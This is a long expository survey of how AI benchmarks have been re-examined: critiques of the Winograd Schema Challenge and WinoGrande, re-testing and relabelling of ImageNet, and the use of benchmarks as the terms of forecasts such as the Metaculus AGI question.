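These 37 questions can't explain a score of 90%. A program that got all of them right and guessed on the other 236 would average about 57%.

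Trichelair's group also found 131 sentences in which the two candidates can be swapped. In one, Bob collapses in the street and sees Carl coming to help, and the question is which of them was "very ill". Swapping the names should reverse the answer. The group recommended reporting whether a program's answers change with the names, which would expose a program that picks the same name both times.

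### Requiring both sentences of a pair

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave three reasons to doubt the apparent progress: the scoring was too lenient, the questions contained artifacts (accidental clues to the answers), and models had picked up knowledge or reasoning from their large training sets that was mistaken for general common sense.

To make the scoring stricter, they gave a point only if a model got both sentences of a schema right. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score of a pair is

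min(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. They applied this rule to RoBERTa after training it on WinoGrande.

They also gave the model incomplete questions that should have been impossible to answer. One version removed both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". A score above chance on these fragments suggests that something other than the meaning of the whole sentence reveals the answer.

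| Questions | Single sentences | Pairs | Pairs, candidates removed | Pairs, part of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| WSC273 | 89.7% | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| WSC273 without the 37 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

The model's score on WSC273 fell ten points when sentences were graded in pairs, though any system that makes mistakes will score lower that way. Elazar and colleagues used 272 sentences, or 136 pairs, and the scores correspond to 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs. The model therefore missed exactly one sentence in each failed pair. The two sentences have opposite answers, so it must have chosen the same noun both times. Changing the crucial word had no effect on the model's answer in about a fifth of the schemas, but the usual scoring still gave it half marks for them.

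People would lose some points under this rule too. Someone who got 95% of single sentences right would score between 90% and 95% on pairs, depending on how many of the mistakes fell in the same schemas. The model's 79.4% is well below that range but far above chance.

The damaged questions show that the published schemas contain clues their designers missed. Removing Trichelair's 37 questions left some of these clues in place and barely changed the model's score on complete sentences. The model also did about twice as well with complete pairs as with pairs that lacked the candidates, so most of its success depended on information missing from the fragments. Memorization may account for some of the rest, since the model got the trophy schema right from both kinds of fragment, and that schema appears often on the web, where RoBERTa's training text came from.

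### What the models had before fine-tuning

Elazar's third reason concerns where the knowledge came from. In one Winograd sentence, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of steel". A WinoGrande training question is about which of two properties, one steel and one wooden, was harder. A model could learn from the second that steel is hard and use this to answer the first, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. Elazar and colleagues argued that common sense involves too many facts to teach this way, so a fair test should measure what a model has learned before it sees any Winograd questions.

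Researchers tested six models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the special word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". A pair counted as correct only if the model got both sentences right. The best pair score on WinoGrande was 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance if it prefers the same word in both sentences of a pair, because it then gets one right and one wrong.

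Elazar and colleagues concluded that popular language models "perform randomly" under this test. Their own results on the original schemas do not fit that description, since the two best models got 47.8% and 57.6% of pairs right. They gave more weight to WinoGrande because it had fewer artifacts, but acknowledged that its sentences are less natural, so a model trained on ordinary text may do badly on it.

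They also trained models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande questions. Apart from an early jump in one model, scores rose very slowly. This supports their claim that fine-tuning is an inefficient way to teach common sense, but it doesn't rule out that larger models would learn more from ordinary text.

### WinoGrande: a larger and harder test

Sakaguchi and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, built WinoGrande because models were passing the old test while showing little sign of general common sense. It has 43,972 questions, about 160 times as many as WSC273, and each has a blank where the old test had a pronoun.

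Experts had found schemas slow to write, so the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.40 for each pair of sentences. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, the researchers gave each one a random article from WikiHow, a how-to website, and required both sentences to include a word from it. Each sentence had to contain 15 to 30 words, and the two had to share at least 70% of their words. The workers wrote about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked whether each question had a clear answer and whether the words around the blank gave it away, and 68% of the questions passed.

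The researchers then used an algorithm called AFLITE to remove questions with clues that people might not notice:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn every remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the right option from the embedding. Each classifier then makes predictions for the questions outside its own training set.
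4. For each question, calculate the share of these predictions that are right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as each share is at least 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In one pair that the algorithm removed, a monkey loved playing with balls and ignored some blocks, and the reader must work out which toys he found "exciting" or "dull". The positive word goes with the toys he loved and the negative word with the toys he ignored. Many workers had written sentences on this pattern, so a program could learn it without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. In a pair that the algorithm kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

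The filter left 12,282 questions, and the researchers used 1,767 of these as a test set with hidden answers. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people. The human score is based on the majority vote of three workers on each question, so it may be higher than one person's typical score.

RoBERTa also supplied the embeddings for the filter. If its embedding of a question reflected real knowledge about the world, the classifiers could have used that to find the answer, and the filter would have removed the question. Part of the gap between RoBERTa and people may therefore come from how the researchers selected the questions.

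The training results are also hard to interpret. RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when trained on all 40,938 questions, including about 31,000 that the filter had removed. It did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions, but scored 74.7% with a similar number drawn from the unfiltered set. The removed questions may have let the model learn shortcuts that still worked on the test, or they may simply have been easier to learn the task from.

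Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that 2019 models would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. Researchers instead closed most of the gap with larger models trained on WinoGrande and other question sets. Kocijan and colleagues report that scores rose to 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020, and to about 91% in 2021 with a system called UNICORN.

### Whether the new questions were valid

Kocijan and colleagues object that many WinoGrande questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader must decide which of them had terrible nerves. "Anxiety" and "nerves" appear together so often that word association gives the answer. In another, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", which the sentence has already made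 clear. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them", is hard for anyone to follow.

The filter also split many pairs by removing only one of the two sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without its twin, a question no longer protects against programs that ignore the changed word.

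In Elazar's tests, a RoBERTa model scored 78.3% on all 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set but only 71.5% on the 568 that still had twins, which implies about 84% on the unpaired questions. The difference is large enough to cast doubt on comparing UNICORN's 91% with the human score, since both cover paired and unpaired questions together.

### WinoWhat: the same questions in other words

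In *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues tested whether models could still answer WinoGrande questions after rewording. They rewrote the validation set so that each sentence ended with the blank. The question about the two boys, for instance, could end with "so the one who had less time to get ready for school was ___". Five large language models proposed paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best one for each question. They also removed 82 of the 1,267 questions for faults such as bad grammar or an obvious word association.

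All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the paraphrases, by between 6 and 12 percentage points:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

The researchers also sorted the questions by whether they required physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal knowledge. The paraphrasing affected every category at least some of the time.

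Gevers and colleagues then looked for evidence of memorised answers. They found no validation questions in the training text of the Pythia models and only 22 in LLaMA 1's, mostly quoted as examples in academic papers. Both families still did worse on the paraphrases, and LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on those 22 questions. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop on WinoGrande, though 22 questions are too few to detect a modest effect.

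The drop was much larger on a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences, which had been on the web for years. LLaMA 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on these, and from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande test questions. RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original sentences. The larger drop is consistent with models having memorised some of them.

However, moving the blank to the end also changed how the researchers scored the answers. For the original questions they used Trinh and Le's partial score, which is the probability of the words after the candidate. The paraphrases have no words after the blank, so the researchers had to use the probability of the candidate itself, which favours common words and usually shorter phrases. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the new scoring could explain the drop. They think the new score measures the ability better, but their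 results cannot separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the wording.

The scoring method can change a model's result a great deal. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for Gemma 2 27B, while Gevers and colleagues measured 66%, lower than their result for the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Their finding that models are sensitive to the form of the question is well supported. Supporting the stronger claim, that the models were not reasoning, requires a comparison in which only the wording changes.

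### The creators' verdict

By 2022, three of the challenge's early organisers and authors had joined Kocijan and others to write its history. Kocijan and colleagues say the challenge had three aims: to be easy for people while clearly involving common sense, to be easy to mark, and to be an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They judge that it achieved the first two but failed at the third, and they draw four lessons.

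The Winograd Schema Challenge is a reason to be cautious with proxy tasks. Its designers had argued that a program able to resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in general. They later came to think both claims were false.

A machine does not have to use a human method. People seem to use their knowledge of size and containers to understand the trophy sentence, and the designers had inferred that a program would need the same knowledge. But language models could get the right answer from patterns in text.

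A benchmark should cover as much as possible of what it is meant to measure, but the Winograd schemas hardly touched on ethics, crafts or farming, and only one required reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. However, Kocijan and colleagues thought that language models would probably have solved schemas on these subjects too, so broader coverage alone might not have stopped the models from passing the test.

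The easiest tests to mark may not be the most convincing. The organisers had decided not to require explanations because they had no clear way to mark them. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that this made the test easier to beat, but add that they would probably have been writing about the difficulty of marking if explanations had been required.

The second lesson weakens the original argument most. The schemas were supposed to be hard because only commonsense knowledge could distinguish the two readings. Once another method could also distinguish them, the score no longer showed which method a program had used, and changing the pass mark would not have solved this problem.

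A critic could reasonably accuse the organisers of changing their standard after declaring a pass mark. Davis had said in 2015 that he would be ready to credit statistical techniques with general intelligence if they resolved the pronouns, but when they did, he declined. He and his co-authors called their earlier reasoning a mistake, but they also had some independent evidence for their new position. Other researchers had written right and wrong explanations for the answers to Winograd questions, and models that chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation.

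### Models without special training

The case against counting these results as a pass is weaker for models such as GPT-3, which did not need fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions. Kocijan and colleagues concede that Elazar's study concentrated on fine-tuned systems and does not cover these later successes. Elazar's group did test models without fine-tuning, but only older and smaller ones.

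The main objection to GPT-3's result is leakage. Elazar and colleagues point out that its training text included some of the Winograd questions, so its score of 88.3% on WSC273 may be too high. Testing it on another 60 schemas, which Davis wrote in 2015 and kept unpublished, would largely remove that doubt.

This objection applies less to GPT-3's score on WinoGrande, because those questions were new and later searches found very few of them in web text. GPT-3 scored 77.7%, close to the 79.1% that RoBERTa had reached after training on 40,938 examples. This is strong evidence that general training on text helps a model answer such questions. Gevers and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, scored 87.5% when given only a few examples.

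Kocijan and colleagues also wrote that common sense "still stands as one of the major challenges facing AI", referring to the systems of 2022 and early 2023. They based this judgement on nonsensical answers from language models and on failures in speech recognition, vision and robotics, without a single measure that later researchers could repeat. They suggested that better tests might ask a system to answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, which is evidence that the judgement does not describe current systems, though routine use does not show how reliable the models are.

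WinoWhat does little to update that judgement, because the newest models it scored, the Gemma 2 family, date from 2024. The researchers did use stronger models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, to write the paraphrases. Rewriting a schema without changing its answer is a more open-ended task than choosing between two nouns. The models' suggestions were often usable without changes, but in 433 cases the researchers had to correct even the best of the five suggestions.

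## Testing ImageNet again, 2011 to 2026

The winning top-5 error on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to about 2% in 2017. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of this improvement was real. Some of it could be illusory if researchers had fitted their systems to one set of test images, if many of the labels were wrong, or if the gains were limited to pictures like ImageNet's.

Most of this work uses the 50,000 validation images, because most papers report results on them rather than on the secret test set. Anyone can download the validation labels and score a system as often as they like, so the risk of adaptive overfitting is higher than it was in the contest. These papers usually count only a system's best guess, so the accuracy figures below are top-1 unless stated otherwise.

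### A second set of test images

To test for overfitting, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr with similar searches. They took only pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's, since cars and phones have changed.
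2. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk grids of 48 pictures and asked them to mark those containing a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the grids included some original validation images.
3. They calculated each picture's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who marked it.
4. For each of the 1,000 categories, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the pattern among the original ones. They then checked the pictures by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

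Every system they tested did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points:

| System | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The top-5 accuracy of the best system, from 2018, fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners. Chance can't explain the drop, because the 95% margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one point.

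A drop like this could come from overfitting or from some difference between the old and new images. One system's scores can't separate the two explanations, but the scores of many systems can help. Later systems came after more years of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had produced their gains, they should have lost the most on new ones. Recht and colleagues found instead that one line fitted all the systems well:

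new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Gains on the original images came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. PNASNet scored 26.4 points higher than AlexNet on the original images and 28.2 points higher on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both lists, and PNASNet moved from first to third.

The slope of 1.11 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images can produce it without any change in the systems' relative skill. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which a system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system's accuracy is then

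Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A higher μ lowers the number in brackets by the same amount for every system, but costs more percentage points when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. Measured on the scale inside the brackets, AlexNet's drop was about 0.31 and PNASNet's about 0.36, and PNASNet's lead shrank by about 6%. That leaves room for a little overfitting by the later systems, though nowhere near enough to account for their gains.

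The same team also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures on which researchers can tune systems with little computation. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new test set, and the newest systems lost the least. These results agree with the Kaggle records, in which overfitting was usually mild. But Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss any overfitting that lowered every system's accuracy by about the same number of points.

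### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how they chose the images were responsible. To check, they assembled two more test sets from the same candidate photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
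| The ten highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

As far as the researchers could tell, the labels in all three sets were correct, yet average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between sets. That is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. The matched set should have been the fairest comparison because it was matched to the original images, which had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment.

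Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, while the new candidates came from a pool with many poor pictures. If seven of ten workers selected a picture from each source, the new picture's measured frequency was therefore more likely to be too high.

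They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and the other fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that came up heads each time, the chosen coins look like the rigged ones, but further flips would show the difference.

In a simplified version of their model, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. If α and β are both 2 and there are ten workers, 71% of the set resembles ImageNet and 29% resembles the pool. Adding workers reduces the share that resembles the pool, but it never reaches zero.

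Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers judging each picture. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so people also found the new images harder to recognise, or at least less convincing as examples of their categories. The researchers also rebuilt a matched test set from the 2019 data using only five workers' votes per picture, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicted.

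They next estimated what the drop would have been if the match had been exact. Reweighting the new images by the new votes reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fuller model of the noise to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On this last estimate, selection bias explains about 70% of the original drop. The exact share depends on the model, but it is at least half under all three methods.

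After the correction, the slope of the line was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. There was no longer evidence that newer systems gained more on new images than on old ones, but there was still no sign that their gains were disappearing. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting or from other differences between the images. Even if overfitting caused the whole gap, it would be small compared with the 26 points between AlexNet and the best system of 2018.

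### Wrong and missing labels

Recht's team copied ImageNet's labelling method, so their results could not reveal faults in it. The original workers judged each picture against a single proposed category. A worker asked whether a picture showed a "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, might accept a school bus without knowing that ImageNet also had a category for school buses.

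Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, therefore showed people several possible labels at once. They used six varied image classifiers to suggest labels, and kept the original label without further checks when all six agreed with it. Five people judged each of the remaining 24,889 images against up to eight labels at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 because no label had enough support. Under their new score, ReaL accuracy, a guess is right if it matches any of an image's accepted labels.

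The original labels scored only 90.0% on this measure, so about one in ten was not among the accepted labels. Two of the best classifiers of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at 90.6% and 90.5%. Noisy Student's 0.8-point lead over BiT-L on the old labels almost disappeared on the new ones.

More generally, an extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half of the systems tested, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues argue that the leading systems had partly learned the quirks of the labelling. For example, pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that picked one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's label only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, so it had evidently learned which object ImageNet's label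 was likely to name.

A system can learn this habit from the training images without seeing the test set, so it is not adaptive overfitting. The habit would also carry over to any new test set labelled in the same way, so Recht's replication would not have exposed it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to reduce the number of images people had to check. It flagged 5,440 validation images where a classifier was much more confident in some other label than in the given one. Five workers reviewed each flagged image, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. They confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. In 1,428 of these, a majority agreed on the algorithm's alternative, and in 597 a majority thought both labels applied. Nobody checked the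 images the algorithm had not flagged, so the true number is probably higher.

Correcting these errors did not change the ranking of the systems that Northcutt and colleagues tested, partly because the errors were fairly rare. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to give the original wrong label, and less likely to give the right one. If the prevalence of such images rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

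Vaishaal Shankar and others, including some of Recht's team, published an expert relabelling in 2020. It covered 20,000 validation images and found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of them, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of ImageNet mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes the scoring that Shankar's group recommended, which leaves out problematic images, accepts any label the reviewers marked as correct or unclear, and gives every category equal weight. The order of the systems was largely the same under this measure as under top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

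### All 50,000 images relabelled

The most thorough check so far is from August 2026. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel the whole validation set. The annotators worked through groups of related categories, studied each group before labelling, and drew a box around every object that stood out. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

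| Study | Images people reviewed | Original label wrong | More than one valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | 10% of images kept | 15% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | | about 20% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | at least 5.8% | |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | about 12% | 33% |

The figures differ because the researchers had different standards. The contest organisers found far fewer errors in their own check, but they did not ask whether another category fitted better. Volkov's annotators traced one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder. Few people could have noticed that mistake from the photograph alone. The share of images with several labels also depends on how small an object has to be before annotators ignore it. Volkov's team first labelled everything visible,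 but gave this up because the results depended on how hard each person looked.

They then rescored ten systems, leaving out the images with no valid label. The last column below covers the 2,763 images that have one correct label and a different original label:

| System | Original labels | New labels | Right where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
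| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, gained almost nothing from the corrections. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model for text and images, gained five points. It was still far behind EVA-02 overall, but did better on images whose original label was wrong. Some of this advantage may come from the relabelling, since the annotators could see suggestions from similar models during their second round of checks.

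The top two and bottom three of the ten systems kept their places. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh. Four of the 45 pairs of systems changed order, and in each a system trained to match pictures with captions overtook one without that training. Rankings were therefore less stable between systems trained in different ways.

Label errors also affect the comparison with people. Russakovsky and colleagues measured a human top-5 error of 5.1%, and the winning system of 2015 was about 1.5 points better. With five guesses, a person can often include both the right label and the wrong one, so the 12% does not convert directly into human errors. But a system trained on ImageNet can learn which mistakes its labels tend to contain, and so score on images where a person gets no credit for knowing the right answer. Because more than 1.5% of the labels may be wrong,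 a difference of 1.5 points is too small to show whether people or systems recognise objects better.

Many of the remaining errors may be valid answers. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a study in which nearly half of the apparent mistakes on images with several labels were valid. The best systems still made some mistakes that a human reviewer could easily spot.

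Volkov and colleagues also estimate that Recht's test set has at least 436 mislabelled images. They looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On the original images this answer disagreed with the corrected label 4.7% of the time, but on Recht's images it disagreed with the given label 11.2% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels. But harder images could also cause both systems to make the same mistake, so the true number may be lower than 436. If 436 is about right, wrong labels could explain much of the 3.6-point drop that selection bias does not explain.

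### Other pictures and other tasks

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros raised a broader problem in 2011, before deep networks won the contest. They trained systems on one image dataset and tested them on others, to measure how much each dataset's peculiarities shaped what the systems learned. Datasets of the time were known to lack variety, and ImageNet's size and range were partly a remedy for this. But its pictures still came from web searches, and people had put most of them online for other purposes.

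In 2019 Simon Kornblith and others took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and retrained them on 12 other image collections. The networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the new tasks too. This was good evidence that researchers had not merely learned to sort ImageNet's own photographs. However, all 12 collections also came from the web.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the exercise with six collections that specialists had made for practical purposes. They retrained 19 networks, from AlexNet at 57% on ImageNet to networks at 83%, and tuned the settings for each task. With all 19 included, accuracy on ImageNet seemed to predict results on the new tasks well. Among the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship was much weaker. The last column below multiplies the slope by 13 points, the distance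 from 70% to 83%:

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope | Expected gain (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

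A flat line can also mean that a task is saturated, like MNIST, so a better network has little to gain. To check for this, Fang and colleagues took four of their tasks from Kaggle, where competitors had already shown what scores were possible. In the eye disease contest, the winner scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Two of the researchers' networks scored 0.896 after extra training data and other improvements, and ResNet-152, a deeper version of one of them, scored 0.890. So there was room to improve, but a better ImageNet network did not raise the score. Varying the colours and angles of the training images raised it by about 0.03 by itself. The satellite task had no Kaggle leaderboard, so its flat line is harder to interpret.

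The early gains, from AlexNet to the networks of 2014, thus carried over to many kinds of images. Later gains carried over well to other web photographs but often not to specialist images. The camera-trap task is a partial exception, since a newer network with 85.4% on ImageNet reached 83.4% on it. Fang and colleagues took this as a sign that further progress could still help there.

Other researchers kept ImageNet's categories but changed the pictures. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows familiar objects in varied everyday settings, and its creators tried to control for biases in how people photograph things. It is a harder test than Recht's because its pictures are deliberately unlike ImageNet's and systems are not retrained for them. A low score on ObjectNet is therefore evidence of distribution shift, but little evidence of overfitting.

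Volkov's boxes let the researchers test how much systems rely on an object's surroundings, a question that went back to PASCAL VOC. When they cropped each image closely around its largest object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Gemma 4, a general model from Google, fell less, from 75.4% to 69.8%. Some of EVA-02's loss may come from the unfamiliar framing, since it had trained on whole pictures. Even so, it recognised about four-fifths of the largest objects without their backgrounds.

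### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet as a case study of what a benchmark score can support. They write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of systems F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. To conclude from a low ImageNet error that a system is equally good at classifying images in general, a researcher has to make three assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka find problems with each:

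- The score must be a sound estimate for new images of the same kind (internal validity). Years of reuse cast some doubt on this, although Recht's results suggest that the damage was small.
- The score must hold up on other relevant datasets and measures (external validity). Accuracy can fall sharply after even small changes to the images.
- The test must represent the task properly (content validity). ImageNet's single labels and its many breeds of dog count against this. Its top-5 rule also gives full marks to a system that calls a miniature schnauzer a "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

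They accept that a system that ranks higher on ImageNet will tend to rank higher on other image classification tasks, but they conclude that its ImageNet error rate is not an estimate of its error rate on image classification in general.

Their evidence includes LAIONet and ImageNot, two newer datasets that Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of the Ladder, built with colleagues. Models were much less accurate on both than on ImageNet, but their ranking stayed the same. For ImageNot, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known types of network on the new data and found that each improvement produced roughly the same gain as it had on ImageNet. They argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark to track engineering progress, even if nobody can say what a score of 80% means outside that benchmark.

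Recht's difficulty model suggests why rankings change less than absolute scores when the test changes. Harder pictures lower every system's score, but the more skilled system still scores higher. Many wrong labels also leave rankings unchanged. If two systems both give the right answer for a mislabeled picture, both lose a point and the difference between them stays the same. Every change in the pictures or labels directly affects an absolute score.

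The protection fails when a change affects some systems more than others, as when Volkov's corrections favoured systems trained on captions over systems trained on ImageNet's labels. It also fails when the new task requires different skills, which is why Fang's results seriously limit Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion. Among networks scoring above 70% on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet score and performance on diabetic eye disease was 0.06, so a clinic choosing between two of them would learn almost nothing from their ImageNet ranks.

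## Benchmarks as the terms of bets and forecasts, 2017 to 2026

Researchers built ImageNet and the Winograd sets to compare systems. From about 2017, people who disagreed about the pace of AI also used tests like these to commit publicly to predictions. Someone who expects fast progress can name a benchmark, a score and a date, and a skeptic can bet against that prediction.

### The EFF's collection of metrics

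In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gathered AI test results in one public notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). Eckersley and Nasser wanted to see what people could learn from the data about the likely effects of AI. They merged several earlier lists, including one by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, and sorted the material into three levels. A problem is an important kind of task, such as recognising what is in a picture. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a test dataset. A measurement is one program's score at one time.

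They also labelled problems by who could solve them: most capable people, only the very best people or organisations, or nobody yet. Some problems had much better metrics than others. They could plot years of ImageNet scores for image classification. The Loebner Prize provided scores for conversation, but they warned that these were not stable because the questions had to change every year. They wrote their own metric for general ability, "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", and marked it unsolved.

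The project ended in 2017. Its collection gave people who wanted to bet on AI a list of questions and scoring rules, but they still had to agree on a pass mark, a deadline and a judge.

### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

Metaculus is a forecasting website, launched in 2015, that combines the predictions of its users and gives more weight to people with good records. In January 2020 it asked when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would appear. Since people disagree about what AGI means, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* defined it as a single system that could do four things:

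1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

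The system also had to be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it was doing in the game. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he had chosen would decide by majority vote. Metaculus later changed the title to refer to the first "weakly general" AI.

A language model had already passed 90% on the published Winograd sentences when the question opened, so without the word "robust" the second criterion would have been out of date from the start. In 2021 another system passed 90% on WinoGrande too. That did not bring the resolution any closer, because the system met only one of the four criteria. If Tᵢ is the date on which some system first meets criterion i, the question cannot resolve before

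max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

It will probably resolve later than that, because one system has to meet all four.

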